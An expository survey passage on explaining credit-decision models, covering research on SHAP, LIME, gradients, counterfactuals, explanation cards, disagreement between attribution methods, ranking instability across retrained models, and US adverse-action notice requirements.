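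The experiments used five real tabular data sets, including one on credit approvals, and three real image data sets. For each data set, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks and explained 20 test cases per network. The credit networks were about 80 percent accurate. One task was to infer from the scores whether increasing a factor would raise the output. To find the true answer, the researchers made 20 altered copies of the case, moving the factor by up to 10 percent of its range in each direction. The other task was to infer whether the output was unusually sensitive to the factor.

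SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed about as well as random guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients, LIME and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over slightly altered copies of the input, did much better on some of the tabular tasks. On images, every method performed about as well as random guessing.

These results are strong evidence against using SHAP scores as advice about small changes. They are weaker evidence against using the scores to explain a refusal, because both tasks tested concern a narrow range around the case, while the scores compare the case with references that may be far from it. In the utilization example, the score of 2 correctly measures how much the move from 30 to 90 percent raised the log-odds, but it doesn't tell the applicant what effect a small change in utilization would have.

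The lender can answer that question by running the model again. Bilodeau and colleagues analyze a simple test for whether an output depends on a factor: try n random values within the range and see whether the output changes. If the output can change by at most L per unit of the factor, and a real dependence produces a change of at least ε somewhere within a range of δ, the test never raises a false alarm and finds the dependence with probability

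1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

In one example, ten factors may all change at once, L is 1, and the test looks for a 1 percent change in output from a 5 percent change in the factors. About 20,000 runs are enough to detect the dependence more than 90 percent of the time. For one factor, the formula gives five runs. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of factors, but a lender that wants to know what happens to one applicant at 80 percent utilization needs only one run. The applicant can't do this herself because she doesn't have the model.

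### Which models an explanation rules out

Günther and colleagues cover more kinds of explanation by asking which models a reader can rule out. The reader starts with a set of plausible models, for example all decision trees. The decision narrows the set to models that give this applicant the same output. The explanation narrows it further, to models for which the same explanation would be correct.

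Now take a random sample of other applicants and list every pattern of outputs that the models in each set could give them. The explanation is informative if there is some chance that the smaller set cannot produce a pattern that the larger set can. If both sets can produce exactly the same patterns for practically every sample, of whatever size, the explanation is uninformative. (An earlier version of the paper instead compared how well the two sets could fit random labels. The November 2026 version keeps that as an alternative.)

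An explanation can rule out some models without narrowing down how the model might treat other applicants. For example, a decision tree's output is constant except where it jumps, so its gradient is almost always zero. Learning that the gradient is zero at the applicant's values rules out trees that jump exactly there, but the remaining trees can still give any sample of other applicants every combination of outputs that was possible before.

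| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if the reader knows that |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Any smooth function, even one with a limited slope | Both the slope and how fast it changes are limited |
| Marginal Shapley scores | A tree of any depth, or a sum of such trees with one factor each | The model is a tree of limited depth |
| Anchor with less than 100% precision | A tree of any depth | The model is a tree of limited depth |
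| Counterfactual from an ordinary search | A tree of any depth, or any continuous function | The model is a tree of limited depth, or its slope is limited and the lender reports the counterfactual's score |

The result on sums of one-factor trees is surprising because these models contain no interactions and SHAP recovers each factor's contribution exactly, but only at the applicant's own value. If the tree for utilization is very deep, knowing utilization's contribution at 90 percent doesn't help predict its contribution at 89 percent.

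The proof for general trees works because marginal scores depend only on the model's average output and its outputs on records that share at least one exact value with the applicant. When factors are continuous, a randomly chosen person almost never shares an exact value with her. A deep tree can therefore give everyone in the sample any outputs and still produce the required scores, using tiny leaves that contain none of those people.

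Günther and colleagues prove that explaining more decisions does not help in these unrestricted classes. Any finite number of gradients, Shapley explanations, ordinary counterfactuals or non-overlapping imperfect anchors remains uninformative. In practice, a regulator with a million explanations could still make good statistical guesses about the model. The theorem concerns what the regulator can rule out with certainty, and the paper leaves conclusions that hold with high probability to future work.

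### Why a faithful explanation can be uninformative

An explanation can be faithful to the record it explains without being informative, that is, without telling the reader anything about other records. For example, "your log-odds of default were 2.5" is perfectly faithful to the refusal in the first section, but anyone who already knows the output learns nothing from it.

A gradient can have the same defect less obviously. For example, a model's log-odds might be 2u + 0.001 × sin(10,000u), where u is utilization as a fraction. The second term never changes the log-odds by more than 0.001, so the model is practically a straight line with a slope of 2. But its exact slope varies between −8 and 12. A lender could truthfully report a slope of −8 at the applicant's utilization, but the applicant would be wrong to conclude that more borrowing helps. Günther and colleagues use linear functions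 with small wiggles like this to prove their first result on gradients.

The definition of informative is also easy to meet, since an explanation meets it by restricting the model's behavior in even a tiny region where other applicants might fall. Günther and colleagues describe informativeness as necessary but not sufficient for a useful explanation.

The negative results apply less strongly to some lenders because many credit factors are not continuous. Thousands of people may share the value "one delinquency", for example. Günther and colleagues show that SHAP is informative when the model is constant within each cell of a fixed grid, as a scorecard with bands is. Even then, linked factors can make the scores uninformative. If two factors are always equal in the data, the model can behave arbitrarily on the impossible records where they differ, and the marginal scores depend on those records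 too.

### Irrelevant factors with high scores

Xuanxiang Huang and Joao Marques-Silva demonstrated a separate problem with yes-or-no factors in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*. They call a factor irrelevant to a decision if it appears in none of the smallest sufficient reasons for that decision. An irrelevant factor is also absent from all the smallest sets of changes that would reverse the decision.

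One of their examples can be adapted to credit. Suppose a lender approves people with a long credit history if they have no delinquency, and people with a short history if their utilization is low. It refuses an applicant with a long history, a delinquency and low utilization. Utilization is irrelevant to this refusal because the model doesn't use it for long histories. But if all eight combinations are equally likely and approval counts as 1, low utilization gets a Shapley score of 1/8. The score comes from averaging over incomplete records in which the length of the history is unknown.

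An irrelevant factor can even outrank every relevant one by magnitude. In a four-factor example, one factor, such as having a guarantor, is enough for approval on its own. The model approves an applicant who has no guarantor, so that decision depends on the other three factors. The missing guarantor is irrelevant, yet it scores −0.172, while each of the other factors scores 0.120.

The −0.172 correctly measures how much the model's expected output falls when someone learns there is no guarantor. But a person who asks why a model made a decision wants to know what the decision depended on, and this decision did not depend on whether there was a guarantor.

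Such cases are common in small models. Huang and Marques-Silva checked all 65,536 yes-or-no functions of four factors, and in 62 percent of them, an irrelevant factor outranked a relevant one for at least one record. Each function has sixteen records, and the problem affected about 10 percent of records across all the functions. In decision trees trained on six benchmark data sets, the share of affected records ranged from 3 to 59 percent. These data sets are artificial logic problems with six to ten yes-or-no factors, so the rates may be quite different for credit models. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*, proved that such functions exist for any number of factors from four up.

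Nor is the problem confined to yes-or-no outputs. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds*, give this example with two factors and an adjustable number α:

| First factor | Second factor | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 − 6α |
| 0 | 1 | 1 + 2α |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

For the last record, the first factor alone fixes the output at 1, but it scores 0. The second factor scores α, which can be arbitrarily large. The first factor scores 0 because its score averages two opposite effects. Learning its value raises the expected output by α if the second factor is unknown and lowers it by α if the second is known.

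### Changing what the scores divide

The Shapley formula divides up whatever quantity the user assigns to each set of known factors. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2024) keeps the formula but replaces the expected output with 1 if the known factors fix the decision whatever the other factors are, and 0 otherwise. Irrelevant factors then always score zero and relevant ones more than zero. The result is a version of the Shapley–Shubik index, which measures voting power by how often a member's vote turns a losing coalition into a winning one.

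The change reverses the ranking for the refusal in the first section. The four facts in that case can be added one at a time in 24 orders. Short history is the first to make refusal certain in 10 of them, high utilization in 10, delinquency in 2 and recent inquiries in 2.

| Factor | Baseline Shapley score (log-odds) | Score based on fixing the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Short history | 2 | 0.42 |
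| High utilization | 2 | 0.42 |
| Delinquency | 3 | 0.08 |
| Recent inquiries | 2.5 | 0.08 |

The new ranking fits the counterfactuals and sufficient reasons in the previous section much better. But the new scores only help explain which side of the cut-off an applicant fell on, not how far from it. They sum to 1 instead of to the gap in log-odds, and they would be the same if the delinquency added any amount between 2 and 3.5.

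They are also harder to compute. Létoffé and colleagues prove that computing them is NP-hard even for some types of model whose ordinary scores software can compute quickly. As a faster substitute, they use the standard SHAP software to explain whether a record gets the same decision as the applicant, instead of the original output. On six small decision trees with 16 or 24 records each, the usual scores ranked an irrelevant factor above a relevant one for 4 to 15 records per tree. The substitute did so for none, but it comes with no guarantee.

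*The Explanation Game* (2025) adopts the stricter version and attributes the known flaws solely to the old choice of quantity. That seems right for the yes-or-no examples, but changing the quantity doesn't remove the difficulty that Bilodeau and colleagues found. The new scores still reduce many facts about the model to one number per factor, and we can't learn from them what a small payment would do.

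A more modest remedy is to use approved applicants as references. In the example with long and short histories, Baseline Shapley gives utilization a score of zero whichever approved applicant is the reference. But this does not always work, as Létoffé and colleagues report unsatisfactory scores for the baseline method too.

### Whether a lender's limits are enough

Lenders often restrict their models for reasons other than explanation. They may keep trees shallow, smooth a network so that small changes in the data have small effects, or impose a monotonicity constraint, such as requiring that predicted risk never fall as utilization rises if nothing else changes. These restrictions could in principle make explanations informative, although some help much less than one might expect from the theorems.

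Günther and colleagues prove their result about limiting tree depth for a single tree, but credit models usually add up hundreds. A model with 500 trees, each four questions deep, can be rewritten as one tree up to 2,000 questions deep, so it does have a depth limit. But the proof relies on the other applicants in the sample occupying all the leaves, and a tree that deep can have 2^2000 of them. SHAP is then formally informative, but there is no assurance that anyone could ever notice.

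A limit on the slope is more useful for counterfactuals. Suppose a counterfactual has log-odds of −1.5, the cut-off is −1, and the log-odds can't change by more than 0.1 per percentage point of utilization. Then any utilization within 5 points of the counterfactual's also leads to approval, if nothing else changes. The applicant can work this out only if she knows both the counterfactual's log-odds and the slope limit.

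The same limit on slope doesn't make factor scores reliable. Bilodeau and colleagues note that their impossibility theorem still holds under it, and Létoffé and colleagues construct models with limited slopes that still have misleading Shapley scores. Boosted trees have no slope limit because their output jumps.

Monotonicity is more useful. It rules out the second utilization model, in which paying down a card raised the risk, although the applicant learns the direction from the constraint, not the score. It also makes a score of zero easier to interpret. Under Baseline Shapley, a factor in a monotone model never raises the output in one order and lowers it in another, so a zero means that the factor made no difference in any order.

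Rankings remain unreliable even when a model is monotone. The four-factor model is monotone because none of its four marks ever lowers the risk. Delinquency has the highest Shapley score in that model, but removing it alone would not reverse the refusal.

A counterfactual reveals more about a model that is monotonic in every factor. If such a model would approve one record, it would also approve every record that is at least as good in all respects. But lenders may not want to constrain every factor, and if even one, such as age, is unconstrained, the inference fails for applicants of a different age.

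These limits are useful only if the reader knows about them. A lender may know that its model is monotone in account balance, but an applicant who is told only "balance too low" does not.

### Explanation cards

*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) proposes that lenders state such limits alongside the explanation. Its example is a 32-year-old applicant with an income of $50,000 and an account balance of $4,000. The bank refuses her a loan and tells her she would need a balance of $14,000. She plans to raise her income to $55,000, save $5,000 a year and reach that balance at 34.

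Her plan depends on assumptions that the bank has not confirmed. She assumes monotonicity, meaning that a balance above $14,000 or a higher income would not spoil the result. She also assumes that the counterfactual is stable and still holds when other factors change a little. The bank's statement concerns a 32-year-old who earns $50,000, but she will be 34 and earn $55,000 when she reapplies. She may also assume stability around her starting point, so that the same increase in savings would benefit people similar to her.

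Günther and colleagues call a counterfactual stable if the model approves every record inside some box around it, with a lower and an upper limit for each factor. They prove that a counterfactual is informative if it is stable in this sense or if it is stable around the applicant's starting point. A counterfactual with neither kind of stability is uninformative. Knowing only that the model would still approve the applicant if she saved even more is not enough, because that covers only people who match her exactly in everything else.

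An explanation card describes the box in plain language. The sample card, for a decision tree trained on German credit data, advises an applicant without savings to open a savings account and build it up to 100 Deutschmarks. According to the card, this advice holds as long as savings stay above that amount and the applicant does not open a checking account. Housing and other loans make no difference, but a change of job or in the number of dependents could alter the result. Few applicants would guess that opening a checking account might lose them the loan, so the warning could be more useful than the counterfactual itself.

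A second card is for a doctor who uses SHAP to examine a model of heart disease. It shows the scores for age among the 50 patients most similar to the doctor's patient, and how much the prediction actually changes when the software varies each patient's age. In one example, the scores rise with age but the patient's predicted risk falls, because changing the age also changes the scores of other factors. The card would show a wide band of possible changes as a warning not to read the scores as a trend.

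The band is narrow when the model is close to a sum of one-factor functions in that region. Günther and colleagues prove that if each factor's score depends almost entirely on that factor, with a leftover variance of at most ε, such a sum matches the model with a mean squared error of at most d²ε, where d is the number of factors. The bound is useful with a dozen factors. With Nubank's 291 conventional factors, d² is 84,681, so the leftover variance would have to be tiny for the bound to help.

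Cards move the work of checking an inference from the applicant to the lender, who has the model and can run it. For a single decision tree, the lender can read the box from the branches. For a large network or hundreds of trees, the lender needs the kind of verification software described in the previous section to confirm that the model approves every record in the box. If the box turns out to be tiny, the lender learns that its advice is fragile, but it can still check the applicant's actual plan by running the model once for a 34-year-old with an income of $55,000 and a balance of $14,000.

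## When methods, retrained models and tests disagree

A lender that explains the same refusal twice can get two different answers if it uses two methods, retrains the model in between, or judges the candidate explanations by different tests. One of the answers may be wrong, in which case more careful calculation helps. The answers may also differ because nobody decided exactly what the explanation should be about, or because two factors are tied and any order between them is arbitrary. More careful calculation doesn't resolve either of these.

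### Different methods, same refusal

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly use explanation methods. Of these, 22 almost always ran several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Nearly all thought it pointless to compare the sizes of the scores, since a LIME coefficient and a Shapley value measure different things. They cared whether two methods picked the same top factors, in the same order and with the same signs. One had seen two explanations of the same loan denial, one in which a bankruptcy counted toward the denial and one in which it counted against it.

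From these interviews, Krishna and colleagues derived six measures of agreement. The simplest, feature agreement, is the share of the top k factors that two explanations A and B have in common:

|top_k(A) ∩ top_k(B)| / k

Rank agreement counts a shared factor only if it has the same position in both lists, sign agreement only if it has the same sign, and signed rank agreement only if position and sign both match. The other two measures compare how the explanations order a chosen set of factors. Rank correlation runs from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones, and pairwise rank agreement is the share of factor pairs that both explanations put in the same order.

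The refusal in the first section shows that these numbers can be low even when no one has made a mistake. Short history and high utilization each had a gradient of 4 but a Baseline Shapley score of 2. Both methods gave delinquency 3 and recent inquiries 2.5.

| Measure | Gradients compared with Baseline Shapley |
|---|---|
| Feature agreement, top 2 | 0 |
| Rank agreement, top 2 | 0 |
| Sign agreement, all 4 | 1 |
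| Pairwise rank agreement, all 4 | 0.33 |
| Rank correlation, all 4 | −0.78 |

Both sets of scores are correct. The gradients show what removing a single fact would do, while the Shapley scores divide up the whole gap from the reference applicant. The lender has to decide which of these the notice is about, and further calculation can't settle the question. The short history and the high utilization are tied under both methods, so a lender with room for only one has to choose between two equally scored reasons.

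Krishna and colleagues then compared LIME, Kernel SHAP and four gradient-based methods on real data. One data set covered 4,937 defendants scored by COMPAS, the court tool from the second section, and another covered 1,000 German loan applicants. For a neural network trained on the COMPAS data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had a negative rank correlation for more than one defendant. The methods generally disagreed more on the German credit data, which have 20 factors instead of 7. They also disagreed at least as much on neural networks as on logistic regression, which is a weighted sum in log-odds.

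Random error probably explains little of this disagreement, because the researchers used far more samples than usual or kept adding samples until the scores settled. They suggest that complex models make it harder for any method to find the true explanation, so different methods go wrong in different ways. Their results also suggest that the methods disagree at least partly because they measure different things. Plain gradients consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, and Integrated Gradients consistently agreed with a method that multiplies each gradient by the factor's value, but methods from different pairs consistently disagreed. The first pair measures slopes, while the second multiplies a slope by an amount.

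Sarpong and Commey (2026) make this argument for factor scores in general in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*. They trace many disagreements to choices that users rarely see, such as what replaces a missing factor, which reference the method uses and how it defines similar cases. Asking which of two methods is correct is therefore usually the wrong question. That seems right for the pairs above, but it does not excuse every odd score. If LIME's weighted sum fits the model badly even close to the applicant, its scores describe the model poorly, whatever the lender wanted to know.

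Some disagreement is also sampling error. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, repeatedly explained the same 120 predictions of an unchanged model of census incomes. The scores changed every time, and LIME was 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent than Kernel SHAP. Patel's main aim was to see how the scores change when a few age bands replace exact ages. In four of six versions of this test, LIME's raw score for age changed no more than it did when Patel reran LIME. Without that comparison, the noise could be mistaken for an effect of the age bands.

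Later studies of credit data found that methods agree more on which factors matter than on their order. In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), SHAP and LIME shared eight of their top ten factors over 100 explained cases, but LIME's first factor, owning a home, came eleventh under SHAP. On the German credit data, *Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data* (2025) reports that LIME shared only six of its top factors with the SHAP methods. Even Kernel SHAP and TreeSHAP, two ways of computing Shapley values, put only seven of their ten shared factors in the same positions. Sharing eight of ten factors may be good enough for a developer, but when a notice gives four reasons, the order determines which ones the applicant sees.

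People seldom have a principled way to settle such a disagreement. Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers and practitioners pairs of explanations for the same COMPAS prediction. In 68 percent of responses, participants said the two explanations mostly or completely disagreed. They chose Kernel SHAP 66.7 percent of the time, but in 86 percent of responses they relied on an arbitrary rule, such as a favorite method, or did not know how to decide.

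*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training the model so that the methods agree, with a setting for how much agreement the developer wants. The methods could then agree because the model itself has become simpler. If our model added 2 points each for short history and high utilization instead of 4 for the combination, its gradients and Shapley scores would be identical. But agreement alone is weak evidence of faithfulness, because methods that share an assumption can make the same error.

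### Equally good models, different factors

Model multiplicity means that many models can predict about equally well while relying on different factors. In an extreme case, two factors always occur together, as the collections flag from the third section does with a delinquency. One model could add 3 points for the delinquency and ignore the flag, and another could do the reverse. Both would give every real applicant the same score, but a correct explanation would name a different factor for each model.

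Which of the two models a lender ends up with may depend on the random seed, a number that determines the random choices made during training. Lin and Wang (2025), in *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management*, trained 100 boosted-tree models on 30,000 Taiwanese credit card accounts and changed only the seed. The models were almost equally good, with AUC between 0.774 and 0.781. For each model, Lin and Wang ranked the factors by their total absolute SHAP score over all accounts, and they measured the agreement between the 100 rankings with Kendall's W:

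W = 12S / [m²(n³ − n)]

Here m is the number of models and n is the number of factors. S is the sum of the squared differences between each factor's total rank across all the models and the average of those totals. W is 1 if every model gives the same order and 0 if the totals are all equal. Some factors kept a consistent rank across the models, and how consistent a factor was depended on its importance. A single W for the whole ranking is therefore a poor guide for a notice, which lists only the top few of the 79 columns the models used.

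*The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) proves that part of this instability is unavoidable. When correlated factors can stand in for each other, no ranking of factors by importance can be faithful, stable and free of ties at once. A ranking is faithful to a model if it puts one factor above another whenever that model gives the first a higher importance score. It is stable if it stays the same for every retrained model.

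The proof is by contradiction. Suppose one model relies more on income and an equally good one relies more on the debt-to-income ratio. A full ranking has to put one of these features first, say income. If the ranking is stable, income also comes first for the second model. But a ranking faithful to the second model has to put the debt-to-income ratio first.

Caraker and colleagues checked the proof in Lean, a program that verifies every step of a mathematical argument. The core theorem assumes only that two models with opposite orders exist, so its practical relevance depends on when such models arise. If two factors play interchangeable roles in the data, swapping them inside a model gives another model that is just as good and ranks them the other way round. Correlation alone does not make factors change order between retrained models. In real data from Lending Club, three pairs of factors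 were clearly correlated but kept their order because one factor in each pair was plainly more important. In simulated data with a correlation of 0.7, two factors with equal effects swapped places about half the time, and a difference of about 15 percent between the effects was enough to stop this. At a correlation of 0.9, two of the paper's experiments suggest very different thresholds for that difference, about 20 and about 90 percent.

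Caraker and colleagues trained 20 boosted-tree models on each of 77 public data sets to see how common the problem is. They called a data set unstable if, for at least one pair of correlated factors, more than 10 percent of the models ranked the two in the less common order. By this definition, 52 data sets (68 percent) were unstable, including 40 of the 43 with at least 20 factors. The paper's introduction presents the 68 percent as the share of data sets in which the most important factor changes, but the survey did not measure that. A single pair near the bottom of the ranking is enough to make a data set unstable, and data sets with more factors have many more pairs.

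Their best-known example also needs care, because it is an illustration rather than a measured result. They describe a credit model in which income is the top factor in about half of 20 retrainings and the debt-to-income ratio in the other half, so the reason given in a notice depends on chance. When they simulated credit data in which the two factors had a correlation of 0.99, their order changed only 8 percent of the time.

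Sampling error in the scores can't explain most of the instability. Using medical data, Caraker and colleagues computed Kernel SHAP scores 20 times for one unchanged neural network, with different background records each time. Only 11 percent of the 435 pairs of factors were unstable, compared with 87 percent when they trained 20 networks instead. A lender can remove the randomness by fixing the seed or, with some software, by training every tree on all the records and factors. This makes the ranking repeatable, but it does not show that the top factor matters more than the one that might have ranked first instead.

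### Averaging over many models

Caraker and colleagues propose giving up the full ranking. Instead, the lender trains multiple models, averages each factor's importance over them and reports a tie when it can't tell two factors apart. It can still use its original model for decisions, since the others are needed only for the explanation.

Two averages are almost never exactly equal, so the lender needs a rule for when to call a tie. Caraker and colleagues compute

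Z = |average difference| / (s/√M)

where the difference is between the two factors' importance scores in the same model and s is its standard deviation across models. If Z is below 1.96, they treat the order as unreliable. For factors that do differ, they estimate that getting the order right 95 percent of the time takes about 2.71 × σ²/Δ² models, where Δ is the true average difference and σ its standard deviation. If σ is three times Δ, that is 25 models.

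On the German credit data, the applicant's type of job and whether the applicant had a telephone changed order 40 percent of the time, and averaging over 25 models reduced this to zero. Averaging worked less well on the Taiwanese credit card data, where bills from consecutive months are nearly identical. One pair of bills still changed order 16 percent of the time with 25 models.

If two factors are interchangeable in the data, a tie is the correct result and more computing will never break it. But a low Z can also mean that the lender trained too few models to detect a real difference. This is a risk in the first round of testing that Caraker and colleagues suggest, which uses only five models.

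### One applicant, one deployed model

The theorem is about global rankings that have to hold for every retrained model. A notice explains what one deployed model did with one applicant, so it doesn't need to stay the same across retrained models, and without that requirement the contradiction disappears. Caraker and colleagues themselves distinguish between explaining a particular model and explaining what models of that kind generally learn, and their averages serve the second purpose.

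Averaging can even be harmful in a notice. Suppose the deployed model uses the delinquency, as in our example, but half of the retrained models use the collections flag instead. The refused applicant has both, and the reference applicant has neither.

| Factor | Score in the deployed model | Average over retrained models |
|---|---|---|
| Delinquency | 3 | 1.5 |
| Recent inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Short history | 2 | 2 |
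| High utilization | 2 | 2 |
| Collections flag | 0 | 1.5 |

Delinquency drops from first place to a tie for last, and the flag gets half the credit although the deployed model doesn't use it. A notice based on the averages would misdescribe the decision. Grouping the delinquency and the flag avoids this problem, because together they score 3 in each of these models. Caraker and colleagues also recommend reporting a total for each correlated group. The lender can then say that late payments counted against the applicant, but it must still check the deployed model to find out which entry was used.

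A global ranking of factors can be less stable than the rankings for individual applicants. Caraker and colleagues argue that individual explanations are, on average, at least as unstable as global rankings. They are right that averaging over applicants can only reduce how much a score varies between models, but their conclusion assumes that averaging leaves the gap between two factors unchanged, and averaging can shrink that gap. Suppose delinquency scores about 3 and utilization about 1 for half of all applicants, and the reverse for the other half. Both factors then average about 2, so tiny differences between retrained models can swap them in the global ranking, although no applicant's own ranking changes.

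The main reason given for a decision can change from one model to another. Caraker and colleagues simulated 10,000 loan applications and trained 25 models on them. Of the 6,602 applicants who were refused, 43.2 percent had a top reason that differed between models. The simulation made such changes likely, because five of its eight factors were kinds of income, such as salary, bonus and overtime pay, with correlations of 0.7. The most common switch was between salary and bonus, and a notice that said "insufficient income" would have covered both. In another of their simulations, which used income and the debt-to-income ratio, no reasons changed when the correlation between the two was 0.5 to 0.7, but 28 percent changed when it was 0.9.

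If two deployed versions of a model use different factors, two different reasons can both be faithful. The applicant may still find this baffling. Someone who reapplies after the lender has retrained its model could be refused for a new reason even though nothing in their file has changed, and they might have spent months trying to address the first reason.

### Tests that prefer opposite explanations

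Shanklin and colleagues compare three common tests of faithfulness and show that they also disagree, so measuring which explanation is more faithful may not settle these disputes. Let s(x) be the model's score in favor of the decision for an applicant x, φ the list of factor scores, and R the set of factors that the explanation names.

- Infidelity = average over changes I of (φ·I − [s(x) − s(x − I)])²
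- Sufficiency = s(x) − s(x with only the facts in R kept)
- Comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x with the facts in R removed)

Infidelity measures how badly the factor scores predict changes in the model's score when the applicant's data change, so lower is better. Low sufficiency is also better, because it means the named facts alone give nearly the original score. High comprehensiveness is better, because it means the score falls a lot without the named facts. Researchers devised the last two tests for text, where software can delete words. For a loan, the lender can replace a removed fact with the reference applicant's value.

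Applied to the log-odds in our example, the tests give these results for notices with two reasons:

| Reasons in the notice | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Delinquency, recent inquiries | 4 | 5.5 |
| Short history, high utilization | 5.5 | 4 |
| High utilization, delinquency | 6.5 | 7 |
| High utilization, recent inquiries | 7 | 6.5 |

Delinquency and recent inquiries score highest on sufficiency because they add 5.5 points on their own. High utilization and delinquency score highest on comprehensiveness because removing high utilization is enough to cancel all 4 points of the interaction. Replacing high utilization with short history in that pair would do equally well. Infidelity evaluates scores rather than lists. If it is measured by changing one fact at a time, the gradients get a perfect 0 and the Shapley scores get 2. The gradients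 are highest for short history and high utilization, so the three tests lead to three different notices for the same refusal.

Shanklin and colleagues prove the general point with a constructed model with four yes-or-no factors. They find three explanations of one output for which any two of the tests rank some pair of explanations in opposite orders. Switching on a factor never lowers the model's score, so the reversals don't depend on a model that behaves strangely.

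### What a test has to specify

Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the requirement of faithfulness is incompletely specified. An explanation should be true to the model, but a list of factors leaves unclear what is being claimed about the model. "High utilization and a delinquency" could mean that the refusal depended on these two facts, or that they were enough to produce it. Each claim needs its own test. A definite test must specify which altered records to compare with the applicant's, how to assess the model's response to each one, and how to combine the results. Shanklin and colleagues rewrite eight published tests in this form.

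Each choice can change how the explanations of our refusal score. For example, we can change the comparisons by replacing all four facts at once, instead of one at a time, when we compute infidelity. The Shapley scores then get a perfect 0, because they add up to the whole gap of 9.5. The gradients add up to 13.5 and get an infidelity of 16, which reverses the order of the two explanations.

How the notices are assessed matters just as much. Suppose an auditor looks at the decision instead of the log-odds. Keeping only the two named facts leads to an approval for every notice in the table, and so does removing them. All four notices then fail the sufficiency test and pass the comprehensiveness test, so neither test can rank them.

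Some tests combine the results by taking the correlation between predicted and actual changes instead of the average error. If the lender doubled all the gradients, the correlation for single changes would still be 1, but the infidelity would rise from 0 to about 11.8. Correlation is good enough for checking the order of the scores, but it doesn't show that every score is twice as large as it should be.

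Shanklin and colleagues argue that the tests disagree because their formulas define different quantities, not just because they measure the same thing imperfectly. The tests would therefore disagree even if every calculation were exact. This argument is convincing for the three tests above. Errors can add to the disagreement. For example, removing facts can create a record unlike anything in the training data, for which the model's output is arbitrary.

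Shanklin and colleagues' claim that the tests share one standard of accuracy is less secure, because it depends partly on their considering only tests that compare the model's outputs for different inputs. Rudin's objection, described in the second section, is that an explanation can match a model's outputs and still misdescribe its calculations. Someone who takes that view rejects the standard itself, so no choice of comparisons will satisfy them. Shanklin and colleagues acknowledge that people could disagree about the standard, but their framework does not cover tests that examine the model's internal calculations.

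A lender can make the missing choices by first writing down what its reasons are meant to show, as Shanklin and colleagues try to do for adverse action notices. If the claim is that the applicant would have been approved without the named facts, the lender should remove those facts and check whether the decision changes. If the applicant is still refused, even a good (low) sufficiency score would not make the claim true. Where such choices remain open, a provider can influence which reasons a method reports. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for stating the assumptions behind a set of factor scores, which would at least let an auditor see what the lender had calculated.

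## From factor scores to the reasons printed on a notice

Once a lender has scored the factors, it still has to decide which ones to combine, whom to compare the applicant with, how many reasons to print and how to word them. Any of these decisions can change the notice, even if the model stays the same. US law settles some of them and leaves the rest to the lender.

### What the notice has to contain

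Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (*§ 1691. Scope of prohibition* in the U.S. Code), a lender has thirty days after receiving a completed application to tell the applicant its decision. Anyone the lender turns down has a right to "the specific reasons for the adverse action taken". The lender can send the reasons with the refusal or tell the applicant that she has sixty days to ask for them.

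The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) sets out the details in Regulation B. Under the CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, the reasons must be specific and indicate the principal grounds for the decision. A lender can't simply write that the applicant fell short of its internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score. That rules out "your log-odds of default were 2.5", the example from the fifth section, which was perfectly faithful but uninformative to the applicant.

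The official interpretation of the rule, the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, adds several points:

- The reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender actually considered or scored.
- If a scoring system made the decision, the lender may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason.
- The lender must name the real factor even when its connection with credit is unclear to the applicant. The example is "age of automobile".
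- The lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. "Length of residence" will do in place of "too short a period of residence".
- There is no fixed number of reasons, but more than four are unlikely to help the applicant.

The first two points make faithfulness a legal duty, at least for the main reasons. A lender may omit minor factors, but it may not print a harmless-sounding factor in place of the real one. The figure of four is advice, so a lender with six principal reasons can't cite it to justify dropping two. However, the interpretation doesn't define "principal", and for a model with interactions, which reasons the lender must give depends mostly on that definition.

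If both a model and a person assessed the applicant, the lender must draw the reasons from whichever assessment the applicant failed. If one fact, such as a bankruptcy, leads to automatic refusal, the lender must disclose that fact.

The letter may also contain a second list of reasons, for the applicant's credit score. When a lender has used a credit score, the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires it to disclose up to four key factors that lowered the score, or five if the number of inquiries is among them. These factors explain only the score, which may be just one input to the lender's own model. The lender must still explain the refusal itself.

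### The withdrawn circulars

In May 2022 the CFPB issued a circular telling enforcement agencies that lenders owe the same notices when they use complex algorithms. It made no exception for lenders that do not understand their own models well enough to explain them. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) explained how specific the reasons must be. If a lender uses an algorithm and refuses someone because of her profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be an adequate reason, even if the lender believes that the profession matters because of future income. If a lender cuts a credit limit because of where a customer shops, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague, and the lender would have to give details such as the type of shop or its location.

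The CFPB withdrew both circulars on May 12, 2025. They were among 67 documents withdrawn, according to the SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025). In its Federal Register notice (2025), the bureau said it now wants to issue guidance only where doing so is necessary and reduces the burden of compliance. It also said that it was cutting back enforcement and that the withdrawal was not necessarily final.

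The circulars were never binding. The duties they discussed come from the Act and Regulation B, which the withdrawal did not change, so lenders mainly lost the worked examples. The bureau's retreat from enforcement may matter more in practice, although state attorneys general and the banking regulators can also enforce these laws.

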